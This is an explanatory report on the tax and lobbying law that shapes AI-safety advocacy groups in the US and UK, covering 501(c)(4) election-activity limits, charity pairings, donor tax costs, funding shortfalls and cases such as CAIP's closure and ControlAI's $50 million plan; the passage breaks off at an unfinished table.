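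Donor privacy often matters more to a political group than tax treatment. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), observed that an organisation forced from 501(c)(4) status into section 527 keeps a similar tax benefit but has to disclose its donors. Charities fall in between, because they must disclose large donors to the IRS but the names do not go onto a public register. A federal appeals court upheld this disclosure requirement on 25 November 2026, as Beihl (2026) reported in *In Free Speech v. Dark Money Disclosure Case About Large Nonprofit Donors*.

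So far, the legal challenges to the ban on charities campaigning for or against candidates have been on behalf of religious groups. Leddy's *Court Strikes Down Proposed Settlement in Johnson Amendment Case* reports that in 2026 a Texas court rejected a settlement between the IRS and several of these groups that would have severely weakened the ban. By September the Justice Department had told an appeals court that it largely agreed with the groups, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026). The ban remains in the statute, so an AI charity would be taking a large risk if it endorsed a candidate in the hope that the ban would soon end.

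American law has a rule similar to the English one on political purposes. Under Treasury Department regulations, a group is an "action organization", and cannot be a 501(c)(3), if only legislation can achieve its main objective and it campaigns for that legislation. A group that exists to get a law passed against superintelligence fits this description. MIRI, which wants governments to sign a treaty, is nonetheless a 501(c)(3), presumably because studying a problem and publishing a draft agreement can count as research. A charity also becomes an action organization if lobbying is a substantial part of its work, unless it has made the 501(h) election, which limits its lobbying spending on a fixed scale instead.

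The American rule is milder than the English one, because an action organisation of this kind can still qualify as a 501(c)(4). Founders who openly want a new law give up tax-deductible donations, but their organisation remains exempt from income tax.

### Setting up a 501(c)(4)

The founders first file articles of incorporation with the state. These normally give the corporation's name, its purposes and a registered agent, who accepts legal papers on its behalf. They should also contain the same two clauses on profits and leftover assets that make a British guarantee company non-profit. American donors have some further protection because the tax code denies 501(c)(4) status to a group if any of its net earnings benefit a private shareholder or individual.

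The board then adopts bylaws, the internal rules on how directors join and leave, how many must attend for a vote to count, what the officers do and how the board handles conflicts of interest. Many advocacy groups have no voting members, so the directors choose their own successors, with the same trade-off between focus and accountability as in a British company whose directors are its only members. The corporation also needs an employer identification number from the IRS, which banks ask for even if the group has no employees.

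A 501(c)(4) organisation must generally notify the IRS within 60 days of formation, according to the official page for *Form 8976 Notice of Intent to Operate Under Section 501(c)(4)*. Since 9 March 2026 the IRS has required filers to use Pay.gov, the federal payment site. The fee is $50, and the agency rejects the form if the money has not arrived within 14 days, according to the IRS's *Requirement for Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. A late filer owes $20 a day, up to a statutory maximum of $5,000, according to Drake Software's *8976*.

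The IRS acknowledges the notice within 60 days. The acknowledgement confirms only that the agency knows the organisation exists, as Inside Political Law's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations Must Provide Notice to the IRS* (2016) pointed out, but new groups sometimes mistake it for approval. The form is not open to public inspection, so outsiders cannot use it to check a group's claim to be a 501(c)(4).

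A 501(c)(4) does not have to ask the IRS to recognise its status. If it chooses to, it applies on Form 1024-A, which replaced Form 1024 for these groups in 2018. A new charity must normally apply unless it is very small or a church. A favourable determination letter reassures foundations and gives the group some protection if the IRS later changes its mind about the same facts. But applying also invites questions. Freedom Path, a conservative advocacy group, applied in January 2011. The IRS asked for donors' names and details of the group's communications, and issued its final refusal in February 2020. Many groups operate as 501(c)(4)s without applying and defend the status if the IRS examines it.

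The organisation files a Form 990 every year, due four and a half months after its financial year ends. Organisations with gross receipts normally up to $50,000 file an electronic postcard instead, and medium-sized ones can use a shorter version of the form. The full form is public and lists revenue, directors, the highest salaries, grants to other bodies and related organisations. One schedule covers lobbying and campaign spending. Since 2020 a 501(c)(4) has not had to give the IRS its donors' names, but it must keep a record of them. An organisation that files nothing for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption.

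### How much election activity a 501(c)(4) may do

The tax code exempts civic organisations "operated exclusively for the promotion of social welfare". Under a 1959 Treasury regulation, an organisation meets that requirement if it is "primarily engaged" in promoting the common good. The regulation does not count supporting or opposing candidates as social welfare, so the statute, taken literally, would bar such work. The IRS has nonetheless allowed some of it for decades, provided it is not the organisation's primary activity. The IRS implied this in a 1967 ruling on a group that rated candidates and said so explicitly in 1981.

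Neither the statute nor the regulation sets a numerical limit. In 2015, then-IRS commissioner John Koskinen told an interviewer that a group was safe if it spent less than 49% of its money on politics, and agency training materials suggested a similar limit. Many advisers have since treated just under half of spending as the ceiling, but others are more cautious. Law360's *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules* (2025) suggests 40% of annual spending, the limit the IRS used in 2013 when it offered some applicants faster processing. Wagenmaker Law's *Freedom Path's Section 501(c)(4) Journey Continues* advises organisations not to rely on the 49% approach.

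The IRS could have settled the number by regulation, and it proposed new rules in 2013. But since the 2016 financial year, Congress has used a clause in the annual spending laws to bar the agency from issuing general guidance on the question and to tie it to the standards in force on 1 January 2010. Unless Congress changes its position, only the courts can settle the number.

A percentage is of limited use unless people agree on what to count. An advertisement that urges people to vote for a named candidate clearly counts as election activity. For advertisements about policy that mention a candidate, the IRS weighs all the facts, guided by eleven factors from a 2004 ruling. Six suggest election activity, such as the advertisement appearing during a campaign, targeting voters in a particular race or stating the candidate's position on the policy. The other five suggest that it is not election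 activity, such as the advertisement concerning a specific bill or coinciding with a vote on it.

Suppose a group runs a television advertisement asking viewers to tell a senator to support a bill against superintelligence. The advertisement is almost certainly lobbying if it airs in March, the week before a committee vote, and describes the senator only as a member of that committee. The same script looks much more like electioneering if it airs in late October, when Congress is in recess and the senator's opponent has made the bill a campaign issue. Cases between these two are uncertain because the ruling does not assign weights to the factors.

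### Memorial Hermann and the stricter test

*Memorial Hermann Accountable Care Organization v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* concerned healthcare, not elections. A Texas nonprofit coordinated medical care for patients in and around Houston, about 81% of whom had employer health plans from commercial insurers. The IRS refused it 501(c)(4) status because it mainly benefited insurers and healthcare providers. Judge Haynes (2024) agreed, writing for a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

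The judgment matters to campaigners because it adopted a stricter test than the one in the regulation. The nonprofit argued that it needed only to be "primarily" engaged in social welfare, the regulation's standard. Haynes replied that the 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) provisions both use the words "operated exclusively" and should have the same meaning. In 1945 the Supreme Court had held, on an almost identical phrase in another statute, that a single substantial purpose outside the permitted ones destroys an exemption, however important the permitted ones are. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

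If the same test applies to election work, a 501(c)(4) could lose its status by spending far less than 49% of its budget on campaigns. Elias Law Group says that 5% of total activities a year is generally accepted as safe, and that courts have found 16% to 20% to be substantial.

Nonprofit Issues' *Appeals Court Sets Standards For (c)(4) Social Welfare Groups* calls the decision the first by a modern appeals court to reject the "primary activity" argument, but its reach is uncertain. Haynes added in a footnote that the nonprofit would have lost under either test, and a political group's lawyers would no doubt emphasise that. The decision binds courts in only three states, and the tax code lets an organisation challenge a refusal in the federal district court in Washington instead, as Freedom Path, a Texas group, has done. But the IRS argued for the stricter test in *Memorial Hermann*, so it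 will probably apply that test nationally, as Covington's *501(c)(4) Organizations Could Face Additional Scrutiny Following Court Decision* (2024) predicted.

The outcome on the facts also shows that benefits going mainly to private companies do not count as social welfare. A group that drew most of its money from one AI developer, and campaigned for rules that burdened only that developer's competitors, could face difficult questions on this point even if it never mentioned a candidate.

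### Freedom Path and the unanswered question

In 2012 Freedom Path spent heavily on advertisements and mailings that mentioned Orrin Hatch, a Utah senator seeking re-election, or his challenger. Estimates of how much of this was election activity vary. The IRS first put the share at about 60% of direct spending, and its appeals officer later reduced it to 52%. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, only about 30% was "express advocacy", meaning an explicit call to elect or defeat someone. The *Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center and CREW, two organisations that campaign for openness about political money, puts express advocacy at 39% and all spending for Hatch or against the challenger at 84%.

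On 30 September 2025 Judge Jia Cobb ruled that the IRS's standards were unconstitutionally vague as applied to Freedom Path. She held that the standards had to be clearer than ordinary tax rules because they affect political speech, and that the group could not tell which of its communications would count or how much was too much. The IRS had argued in court that anything more than an insubstantial amount was too much, but its refusal letter had relied on the "primary activity" test. The judge thought either uncertainty alone might be tolerable but the two together were not. She also cited a 2013 inspector general's report, which found that IRS staff had picked out applicants for extra scrutiny by name and policy position. Many of the applicants were connected with the conservative Tea Party movement.

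Freedom Path still did not get its exemption. Cobb found "primarily" a sensible standard but could not choose between its possible meanings, and she rejected the group's proposal to count only express advocacy. Normally she would have sent the case back to the IRS, but the spending clause would have forced the agency to apply the standards she had just rejected. She therefore asked both sides to propose better ones.

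Proposed limits on a 501(c)(4)'s election activity range from a complete ban to no limit at all. Freedom Path's main argument is now that supporting candidates is itself social welfare, so a 501(c)(4) could spend everything on elections. Its fallback is a 49% limit. The IRS wants election activity to be "no substantial part" of the whole, but gives no number. Campaign Legal Center and CREW argue for zero, because "exclusively" meant "solely" when Congress chose the word in 1913 and still does. TaxProf Blog's *Freedom Path v. IRS Amicus Brief* sets out a middle position from Donald Tobin, a law professor at the University of Maryland, who would allow an insubstantial amount, defined by a fixed percentage combined with a threshold sum.

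Cobb pointed out that, under the IRS's position, an organisation with, say, 30% election spending would be too political for section 501(c)(4) but not political enough for section 527, and so would have no exemption. Campaign Legal Center and CREW reply that such an organisation can move its election work to a sister 527 that does nothing else. This closes the gap, but donors who want to fund election work would then have to give to a body that discloses their names. Both groups want this disclosure, which many political donors are trying to avoid.

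At a hearing on 12 May 2026, the government asked the court not to set a bright-line test for political activity (Glover, 2026, *US Asks Court To Reject Bright-Line IRS Political Activity Test*). Law360's running list of its reports on the case, *Freedom Path, Inc v. Internal Revenue Service et al*, has no later entry, and there appears to have been no final ruling. The 2025 decision covers only Freedom Path, so other 501(c)(4)s still face the old standards, although they can now cite the judgment if the IRS uses those standards against them.

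### One $10 million budget under the competing tests

Suppose an AI group with 501(c)(4) status spends $4 million on lobbying, $3.5 million on public education and $2.5 million on election activity. Public education and lobbying for its own cause both count as social welfare, so only the $2.5 million spent on election activity might not count.

| Test | Who has used or proposed it | Most it could spend on elections | Does $2.5 million pass? |
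|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Freedom Path, main argument | $10 million | Yes |
| Under half | Freedom Path, fallback; a former IRS commissioner | About $4.9 million | Yes |
| 40% | IRS fast-track offer, 2013 | About $4 million | Yes |
| Not the largest single activity | Freedom Path, as a further alternative | Less than its largest other activity | Yes |
| No substantial part | IRS in court; Fifth Circuit | No fixed figure; $500,000 is probably safe | Probably not |
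| None | Campaign Legal Center and CREW | $0 | No |

The group comfortably passes under the older understanding but probably fails the test the IRS now defends. To be reasonably safe under every standard short of a complete ban, it would have to cut its election spending by four-fifths.

Suppose that $1 million of the lobbying money paid for the television advertisement described above, and that the IRS reclassifies the advertisement as election activity. The election share rises from 25% to 35% with no new spending. Lobbying falls to $3 million, and elections tie with education as the largest activity. A careful treasurer would therefore plan well below whichever ceiling the group's lawyers accept, and would record why each advertisement ran when it did.

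A 501(c)(4) that keeps its status may also owe tax if it spends money on elections. The tax is 21% of its election spending or its net investment income, whichever is smaller. A group that earned $200,000 from its savings and spent at least that much on elections would owe about $42,000. A group with no investment income would not owe this tax, however much it spent on candidates.

### Pairing a charity with a 501(c)(4)

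Many groups want deductible gifts for research and unlimited lobbying for their bill, but no single tax status offers both. The usual solution is to set up two corporations, a charity and a 501(c)(4) affiliate. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on lobbying by charities, reasoning that Congress did not have to subsidise lobbying through deductible gifts and that a charity could lobby more through such an affiliate.

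The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a 501(c)(3) in San Francisco, does research, while its sister organization, the CAIS Action Fund, works on legislation. In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. The charity could also have supported the bill, but months of work on it would have used up much of its lobbying allowance. Unlike the CAIS Action Fund, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4), is better known than its charitable arm, the Center for Responsible Innovation, which can accept tax-deductible gifts for research and education.

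Each corporation needs its own board, bank account, minutes and tax filings. The boards may overlap, and the charity may appoint the other corporation's directors. However, lawyers generally recommend that some people sit on only one board, so that someone has a reason to object if a deal favours the other side. The two corporations can share an office and staff under a written cost-sharing agreement, with timesheets recording the hours staff work for each.

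Suppose the charity employs a policy director at a total cost of $180,000 a year, and timesheets show that she spends 30% of her hours on work for the sister organization. The sister organization owes the charity $54,000 for her time. If a fifth of all staff hours in the office go to the sister organization, and the rent is $200,000 a year, it owes another $40,000. The charity should invoice these sums regularly and collect them. If it lets them go unpaid for a year, it has in effect used tax-deductible gifts to make the sister organization an interest-free loan.

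A 501(c)(4) may freely subsidize its affiliated charity, including its research, office or fundraising. Subsidies from the charity to the 501(c)(4) are much more restricted. The charity may make a grant, but the grant agreement should restrict the money to charitable work. If the agreement allows lobbying, the amount counts against the charity's own lobbying limit. The agreement cannot allow election activity.

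Splitting the work between a charity and a sister corporation can raise the sister's share of election spending, because the IRS tests each corporation separately. The nonprofit in *Memorial Hermann* pointed out that its parent company ran hospitals open to uninsured patients, but Haynes saw no authority for taking the parent into account. If the group with the $10 million budget moved its $3.5 million of education into a charity, the sister would have $6.5 million left, and its $2.5 million of election spending would be 38% of that. If the disputed advertisement also counted as election activity, the share would be 54%, and the sister would fail even the 49% test.

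### How a pair goes wrong

Pairs usually get into trouble in an election year, when the sister is short of money and the charity is not. In a hypothetical example, the charity gives its sister $300,000 in August for "general support". The sister spends it on leaflets endorsing ten congressional candidates who favour a ban on superintelligence. Three of the charity's researchers each spend two weeks comparing the candidates' records for the leaflets and log the time as public education. Their salaries for that time come to about $15,000. The charity also lends its supporter list for the mailing, which would have cost an outside customer $8,000 to rent.

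The charity has now put $323,000 into an election. The researchers' time alone would have broken the rule, because the ban on election activity has no minimum amount. Recording the work as education on timesheets does not help if the leaflets show it was for the election. Separate incorporation does not help either, because it protects the charity only if the charity was paid for what it supplied.

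The IRS can charge the charity a tax of 10% on the amount, here $32,300, and a further 100% if it does not correct the breach. To correct it, the charity must recover as much of the money as possible, in this case from the sister, and set up controls to prevent another breach. Managers who knowingly approved the spending can owe tax personally. The IRS can also revoke the charity's status, which would make new gifts non-deductible. A charity that loses its status for election activity cannot then become a 501(c)(4), so its directors could not simply carry on the work under the looser rules.

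The charity could most easily have protected itself by limiting the $300,000 to non-partisan research, instead of giving it as general support, and asking for receipts. The sister organisation would then have had to find other money for the leaflets or go without. Even with a restricted grant, if the same five people sat on both boards, held one meeting for both organisations and kept a single set of minutes, the IRS could argue that the sister had no independent existence and treat everything it did, including the endorsements, as the charity's own work.

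## Raising money and the limits donors bring with them

The legal forms that leave a group most free to campaign make it harder to fund. Individuals get no tax relief on gifts to a 501(c)(4) or to a non-charitable British company, and foundations can usually pay for only part of what these groups do. The lost relief is small for most individual donors, but the limits on foundations matter more because a handful of large funders supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

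### What a $10,000 gift costs an American donor

Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3), but about 91% of Americans take the standard deduction, a flat allowance, instead of listing ("itemising") their actual deductions, according to the UF/IFAS advice page *New Rules for Charitable Tax Deductions* (2026). For 2025 they could deduct nothing for charity. From the 2026 tax year they can deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*.

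Donors who itemise can deduct far more, within two limits that also took effect in 2026. Individuals can now deduct only the part of their gifts that exceeds 0.5% of their adjusted gross income (Greenberg Traurig, *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026*, 2025). People who pay the top tax rate of 37% also lose 2/37 of the value of their deductions (Johnson & Wales University, *Charitable Planning in 2026*, 2026), so each deducted dollar saves them 35 cents.

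Individuals get no such deduction for gifts to a 501(c)(4) or a section 527 organisation. According to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*, a business can sometimes deduct a gift to a 501(c)(4) as an ordinary business expense, but not the part that pays for lobbying or politics.

The table gives the cost of a $10,000 gift after federal tax for a single donor who makes no other gifts, except where stated.

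| Donor and gift | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(4) | Section 527 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deduction, 22% tax rate, cash | $9,780 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Itemises, $200,000 income, 24% rate, cash | $7,840 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Itemises, $1 million income, 37% rate, cash | $8,250 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Same donor, other gifts already above the 0.5% floor, cash | $6,500 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Same donor above the floor, shares bought for $1,000 | $4,358 | $7,858 | $10,000 |

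The donor with a $1 million income gets no relief on the first $5,000 and therefore saves less than someone who earns $200,000. At an income of $2 million, the floor covers the whole $10,000, and giving to a charity costs the donor as much as giving to a 501(c)(4). Tax matters most to people who already give a lot, for whom $10,000 to a charity costs the same as $6,500 to a 501(c)(4). The 501(c)(4) then has to achieve about one and a half times as much with each dollar to be the better choice.

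Large gifts to a 501(c)(4) are exempt from federal gift tax, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* notes. Other gifts can be taxed when a donor gives one recipient more than $19,000 in a year, although a lifetime allowance of $15 million means that few people ever pay. Some older guides, such as the Texas Politics Project's *Tax-Exempt Organizations and Permissible Political Activities*, show donors to 501(c)(4)s paying gift tax, which was the IRS's long-standing view until Congress exempted these gifts in 2015.

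### Shares in AI companies

Many potential donors work for AI companies and hold shares that have risen steeply. Chen notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Anthropic had listed on the stock market by late November 2026. The listing makes Anthropic employees' shares much easier to value and sell.

The last row of the table shows why they might give shares rather than cash. Suppose an employee has held $10,000 of shares for more than a year and paid $1,000 for them. If she sold them, she would owe up to 23.8% of the $9,000 gain, or $2,142, and keep $7,858. Giving the shares to a 501(c)(4) therefore leaves her $7,858 worse off, while the group receives the full $10,000. A charity would also receive the full amount, and her deduction would save her $3,500. She can deduct such gifts only up to 30% of her income in a year, or less if they go to a private foundation, according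 to CPA Practice Advisor. A gift of shares to a section 527 organisation counts as a sale, so she would still owe tax on the gain.

A 501(c)(4) that does election work should be careful about selling donated shares, because the gain counts as investment income and can trigger the 21% tax on election spending. If it sold shares for $10,000 at a gain of $9,000, it could owe up to $1,890.

Some employees put their shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets them take the tax deduction now and recommend grants later. This choice is hard to reverse because the money then belongs to the charity. It can no longer pay for a 501(c)(4)'s general work, even if the donor later prefers lobbying to research.

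### What a private foundation may pay for

A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) that usually gets its money from one family or company. It faces stricter tax rules than a public charity such as the Center for AI Safety. If it spends money on lobbying or earmarks a grant for lobbying, it owes a tax of 20% of the amount and has to try to recover the money.

A foundation can still support a public charity that lobbies. A general grant is safe if nothing in the agreement directs the money to lobbying. For a single project, the foundation can pay up to the total of the project's non-lobbying costs. If a charity plans a $500,000 project on AI treaties and expects to spend $100,000 of that on lobbying, a foundation can give it up to $400,000.

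A foundation that funds a 501(c)(4) must restrict the grant to charitable work, check the recipient beforehand, obtain a written agreement and regular reports, and tell the IRS about the grant. For example, it could pay ControlAI's American body to study how inspectors might verify a ban on superintelligence, but not to ask members of Congress to vote for one. Many foundations avoid the paperwork by funding only charities, which gives a 501(c)(4) another reason to set up a sister charity. Foundations cannot fund section 527 organisations at all.

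### Gifts in the UK

Gift Aid, the British relief on cash gifts, applies only to charities and a few similar bodies. If a donor who pays income tax at 40% gives £8,000 to a charity, the charity reclaims £2,000 from HM Revenue and Customs, and the donor can claim back another £2,000. The charity has £10,000 at a cost to the donor of £6,000. Giving a campaign company the same £10,000 costs the donor £10,000. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's appeal to large donors, tell readers that their gifts get no tax relief in either country. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

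British donors of shares are worse off than American ones. In the UK, a donor who gives listed shares to a charity pays no capital gains tax on them and less income tax, but a donor who gives shares to a campaign company owes tax as if she had sold them at market value.

The UK also has no equivalent of the American gift-tax exemption for 501(c)(4)s. Gifts to charities and established political parties are exempt from inheritance tax, but gifts to a campaign company are not, and the tax can fall due while the donor is alive. The rate is 20% on the amount above £325,000 given in this way over seven years, so a first gift of £425,000 would cost the company about £20,000 if it paid the tax itself. Few groups receive gifts that large, but ControlAI accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more, so a repeat donor could reach the threshold within a few years.

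Any British charity can pay a campaign company, whether or not the two are affiliated, for work that serves the charity's own purposes. Its trustees should check the company first, restrict the grant in writing and ask how the company spent it. A charity that promotes education in AI safety could fund a company to publish a balanced account of the evidence, and could cover a fair share of the rent for the staff involved. It could also pay for briefings on a bill that would further its purposes. It could not give £50,000 with no conditions, because the company could spend the money on anything its articles of association allow.

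### Who can give anonymously

Donors can generally stay anonymous in both countries. The main American exception is for gifts to section 527 organisations, which Congress required in July 2000 to file regular public reports of their contributions (Joint Committee on Taxation, *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment*, 2022). In the UK, neither charities nor companies have a general duty to publish their donors' names. Election law requires some donors to be disclosed in both countries, but an American donor can sometimes avoid this by giving through a 501(c)(4).

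Donors can also lose their anonymity when someone else discloses the gift. American private foundations list their grants in public tax returns, so a group with foundation money cannot keep the source secret. The German parliament's lobbying register revealed the gift from Secure Future Research to ControlAI's American body. Neither British nor American law would routinely have made that gift public.

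### Is advocacy short of money?

In January 2025, the researcher Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that the foundation Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. Good Ventures gave through Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks. When one funder is that large, a group it turns down has few other sources of funding.

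A user of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, later counted 158 AI grants for 2025 on Coefficient Giving's public list and, by searching for the word "policy", found only three for policy work. The search missed some, and a reader named five more recipients, including GovAI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. One of the five trains journalists, so the list contains at least seven policy grants, or eight if that one counts. The list might also be incomplete, since the funder labels it "featured grants".

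The same user's narrower point is better supported. All of these recipients appear to be charities or projects that charities host, and the only large grant to a 501(c)(4) that the user could find was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2024. The user also compared the more than $100 million that the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the largest AI safety 501(c)(4). Comparing a whole industry with one group exaggerates the gap somewhat, but adding a few more groups of that size would hardly narrow it.

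By autumn 2026 one kind of AI safety advocacy, election campaigning, had plenty of money, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that AI safety committees had become a major source of campaign money. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation and began with more than $100 million, had reported no new donations in the latest quarter.

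Little of this seems to have reached volunteer groups. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup from 25 November, calls grassroots organisations "very underfunded" as both 501(c)(3)s and 501(c)(4)s. Gates says that groups short of money become timid and miss chances to act, and that new funding would help most if it came within weeks. The roundup is partly an appeal. Gates founded Humans in Control, one of the grassroots groups, and most of the groups wrote their own entries, which nobody checked. But if 501(c)(3) charities that organise the public are as short of money as 501(c)(4)s, tax law cannot fully explain the shortage, and funders must also be avoiding the work itself.

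### Money from the AI industry

Much more money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and said it depends on two stock market listings. Even a small fraction of that would transform campaign groups with budgets in the low millions.

It would also tie them to the companies they want to restrain. Chen suspects that the main AI safety funders, including some who never worked at an AI company, hold much of their wealth in AI. Chen asked a few knowledgeable people how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One passed on a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. A crash would cut the donations that groups had relied on when hiring staff. Winning a ban on superintelligence might also reduce donations to the groups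 that campaigned for it, since a company that is not allowed to build superintelligence is presumably worth less.

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement behind much AI safety philanthropy has grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead. A gift from an AI company employee can influence a group even if it comes without instructions. A director who knows that next year's budget depends on Anthropic's share price may hesitate to call for Anthropic to stop training models. A group can reduce this risk by capping any one donor's share of its income and publishing its funding sources, but both policies are expensive for a group already short of funds.

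### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a 501(c)(4) in Washington, pressed Congress to require safety audits of the most advanced AI systems. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that the group would have to close within 30 days unless it found new donors, and it closed later that year.

CAIP had started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Much of that team left soon after the group hired its first professionals, and it reached its full staff of ten only in January 2025. By the time of the appeal, CAIP had met with congressional offices 406 times. Three offices had accepted its edits to their bills, though none of the bills passed.

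Green-Lowe blamed a general preference among AI safety funders for research over advocacy. Todd's account of the categories Good Ventures had dropped partly supports this. CAIP had also endorsed two candidates for Congress, which a funder nervous about politics might well have disliked. Such nervousness persists, and garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, tries to talk funders out of it by arguing that a popular cause gains when partisans adopt it. The main example is President Trump's retreat on tariffs under partisan criticism. But tariffs were already unpopular, and the argument might not apply to a danger many voters have barely heard of.

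Others suspected that funders had doubts about CAIP itself. According to the appeal, one funder had declined because third parties said the group was not a good use of money. A commenter argued that funders rarely criticise an organisation in public, so small donors should be wary of any group that every large funder has turned down. Other readers disagreed. One who had worked with CAIP called its staff highly competent, and another donated $10,000 despite a long list of reservations.

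The group's 501(c)(4) status made fundraising even harder. It estimated that about 40% of its work could have gone through a charity, but it was still waiting for the IRS to recognise a companion 501(c)(3). The group asked for up to $400,000 on Manifund, a charity that passes donations on to small projects. Manifund was willing to commit $50,000, because it could send only a limited amount to 501(c)(4)s. If the founders had set up both bodies in 2023, foundations would at least have had a charity they could easily fund.

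Funders' caution about politics cannot fully explain why CAIP failed to raise money, because ARI, another 501(c)(4) that lobbies Congress, received its $3 million from the field's largest funder less than a year earlier. Funders may have preferred ARI because a former congressman runs it, or because it seemed less connected to elections. Outsiders don't know the funders' private reasons, so they cannot judge how far doubts about CAIP's quality were justified. The closure of one group is also weak evidence of a general shortage of funding.

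### ControlAI's $50 million plan

Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They call the lower budget a rough estimate and give a range of $30 million to $80 million.

ControlAI's case for funding rests mainly on the claim that politicians and the public have never heard extinction risk explained in plain terms. About half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months. ControlAI treats this work like a sales process, measuring each step and trying to improve it, so it expects results to grow with staff. The budget would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, teams in the other G7 countries, $16 million of advertising, and expanding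 the mailing list from 180,000 supporters to 2 million.

Miotti and colleagues also expect less opposition than other campaigns face. They note that the American fight over abortion cost roughly $400 million in 2024 because each side had to outspend the other, whereas almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence. This overlooks that an AI company can oppose a ban without defending extinction. It only has to persuade legislators that the risk is small or that a rival country would ignore the ban, and it can afford to spend heavily on doing so.

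The two percentages come "mostly by gut feeling", according to a footnote that also lists six conditions for success. ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while it grows fast, its estimates of costs and reach have to be accurate, and donors have to keep paying. Extinction risk has to become a top-ten issue in the US and two or three other major countries. Governments then have to act on a correct understanding of the danger. The US and China also have to join the ban, or the countries that support it have to be strong enough to deter those that stay out.

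For the total probability to be 10%, each of the six conditions must have about a 68% chance of holding, given that the ones before it have held. That seems high for the last one. If its chance is only 20%, the other five have to average 87%.

The advertising figures are also hard to reconcile with the aim. Miotti and colleagues think people must see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it, and expect the money to buy around 2 billion views in the US. That is seven or eight views per adult, or three in their low case, shared among several messages. They would therefore concentrate the advertising on perhaps a tenth of adults, but their argument requires awareness to be "pervasive throughout society".

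Support from lawmakers may be weaker than the totals suggest. More than 100 British lawmakers have backed "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but the statement they supported does not mention a ban. CAIP's staff found that when they raised a ban or a pause with congressional aides, they usually got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. ControlAI's more recent briefings of 18 members of Congress may show that attitudes have changed, but a briefing does not commit a member to vote for legislation.

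The plan does not give the chance of a ban at ControlAI's present budget, so donors cannot work out how much of the 10% would come from the extra money. By ControlAI's own numbers, going from $50 million to $500 million a year would add 20 percentage points, or only about two points for each further $50 million.

The plan depends on wealthy donors, because ControlAI says it is not set up to take gifts below $100,000. If each of the 180,000 people on its mailing list gave $25 a year, they would raise $4.5 million, or 9% of the smaller budget.

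## Lobbying ministers and members of parliament in the UK

ControlAI's appeal for $50 million a year relies heavily on its record in Britain, which its founder, Andrea (2026), calls "our proof of concept". About three of its staff briefed members of parliament one at a time and asked each to sign a statement on extinction risk. This is direct lobbying in the everyday sense, but hardly any of it had to be publicly registered, because British lobbying law mainly covers people who lobby ministers for paying clients.

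### What a campaign group has to register

The Transparency of Lobbying, Non-party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014 set up a register of consultant lobbyists. A VAT-registered business must register if a client pays it to communicate personally with a minister or a permanent secretary (the civil servant who runs a department) about legislation, policy, contracts or other government decisions. It must then name its clients every quarter, and the registrar can fine it up to £7,500 for a breach. Businesses that mainly do other work, such as most law firms, are exempt if their lobbying is incidental to that work.

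The Act does not cover ControlAI because its staff lobby for their own employer. They also mostly meet backbenchers, the members who hold no government post, and the Act does not cover contact with backbenchers even by consultants. If ControlAI hired a consultancy to write to the technology secretary, the consultancy would have to register and name ControlAI as its client, but ControlAI's chief executive could send the same letter without anyone having to register. The Act does not cover a charity's own staff either, though CC9 limits the charity's political activity. A group that lobbies at the direction of a foreign state may have to register under the separate Foreign Influence Registration Scheme.

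Under the Lobbying (Scotland) Act 2016, an organisation must register if its paid staff speak face to face with a member of the Scottish Parliament (MSP), a Scottish minister, a special adviser or the Scottish Government's permanent secretary about government or parliamentary business. Video calls count as face to face, but phone calls and emails do not. Unlike the 2014 Act, the Scottish Act covers lobbying by in-house staff and lobbying of backbenchers. It exempts organisations with fewer than ten full-time equivalent employees, unless they exist mainly to represent other people's interests or are lobbying for someone else.

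With 9 to 15 staff, ControlAI may have crossed that threshold while recruiting supporters in the devolved legislatures. It could argue that signing a statement on UK-wide regulation is not part of an MSP's parliamentary work. But registration is free, so a cautious group would register. Wales and Northern Ireland have no comparable statutory register.

| Contact | Public record |
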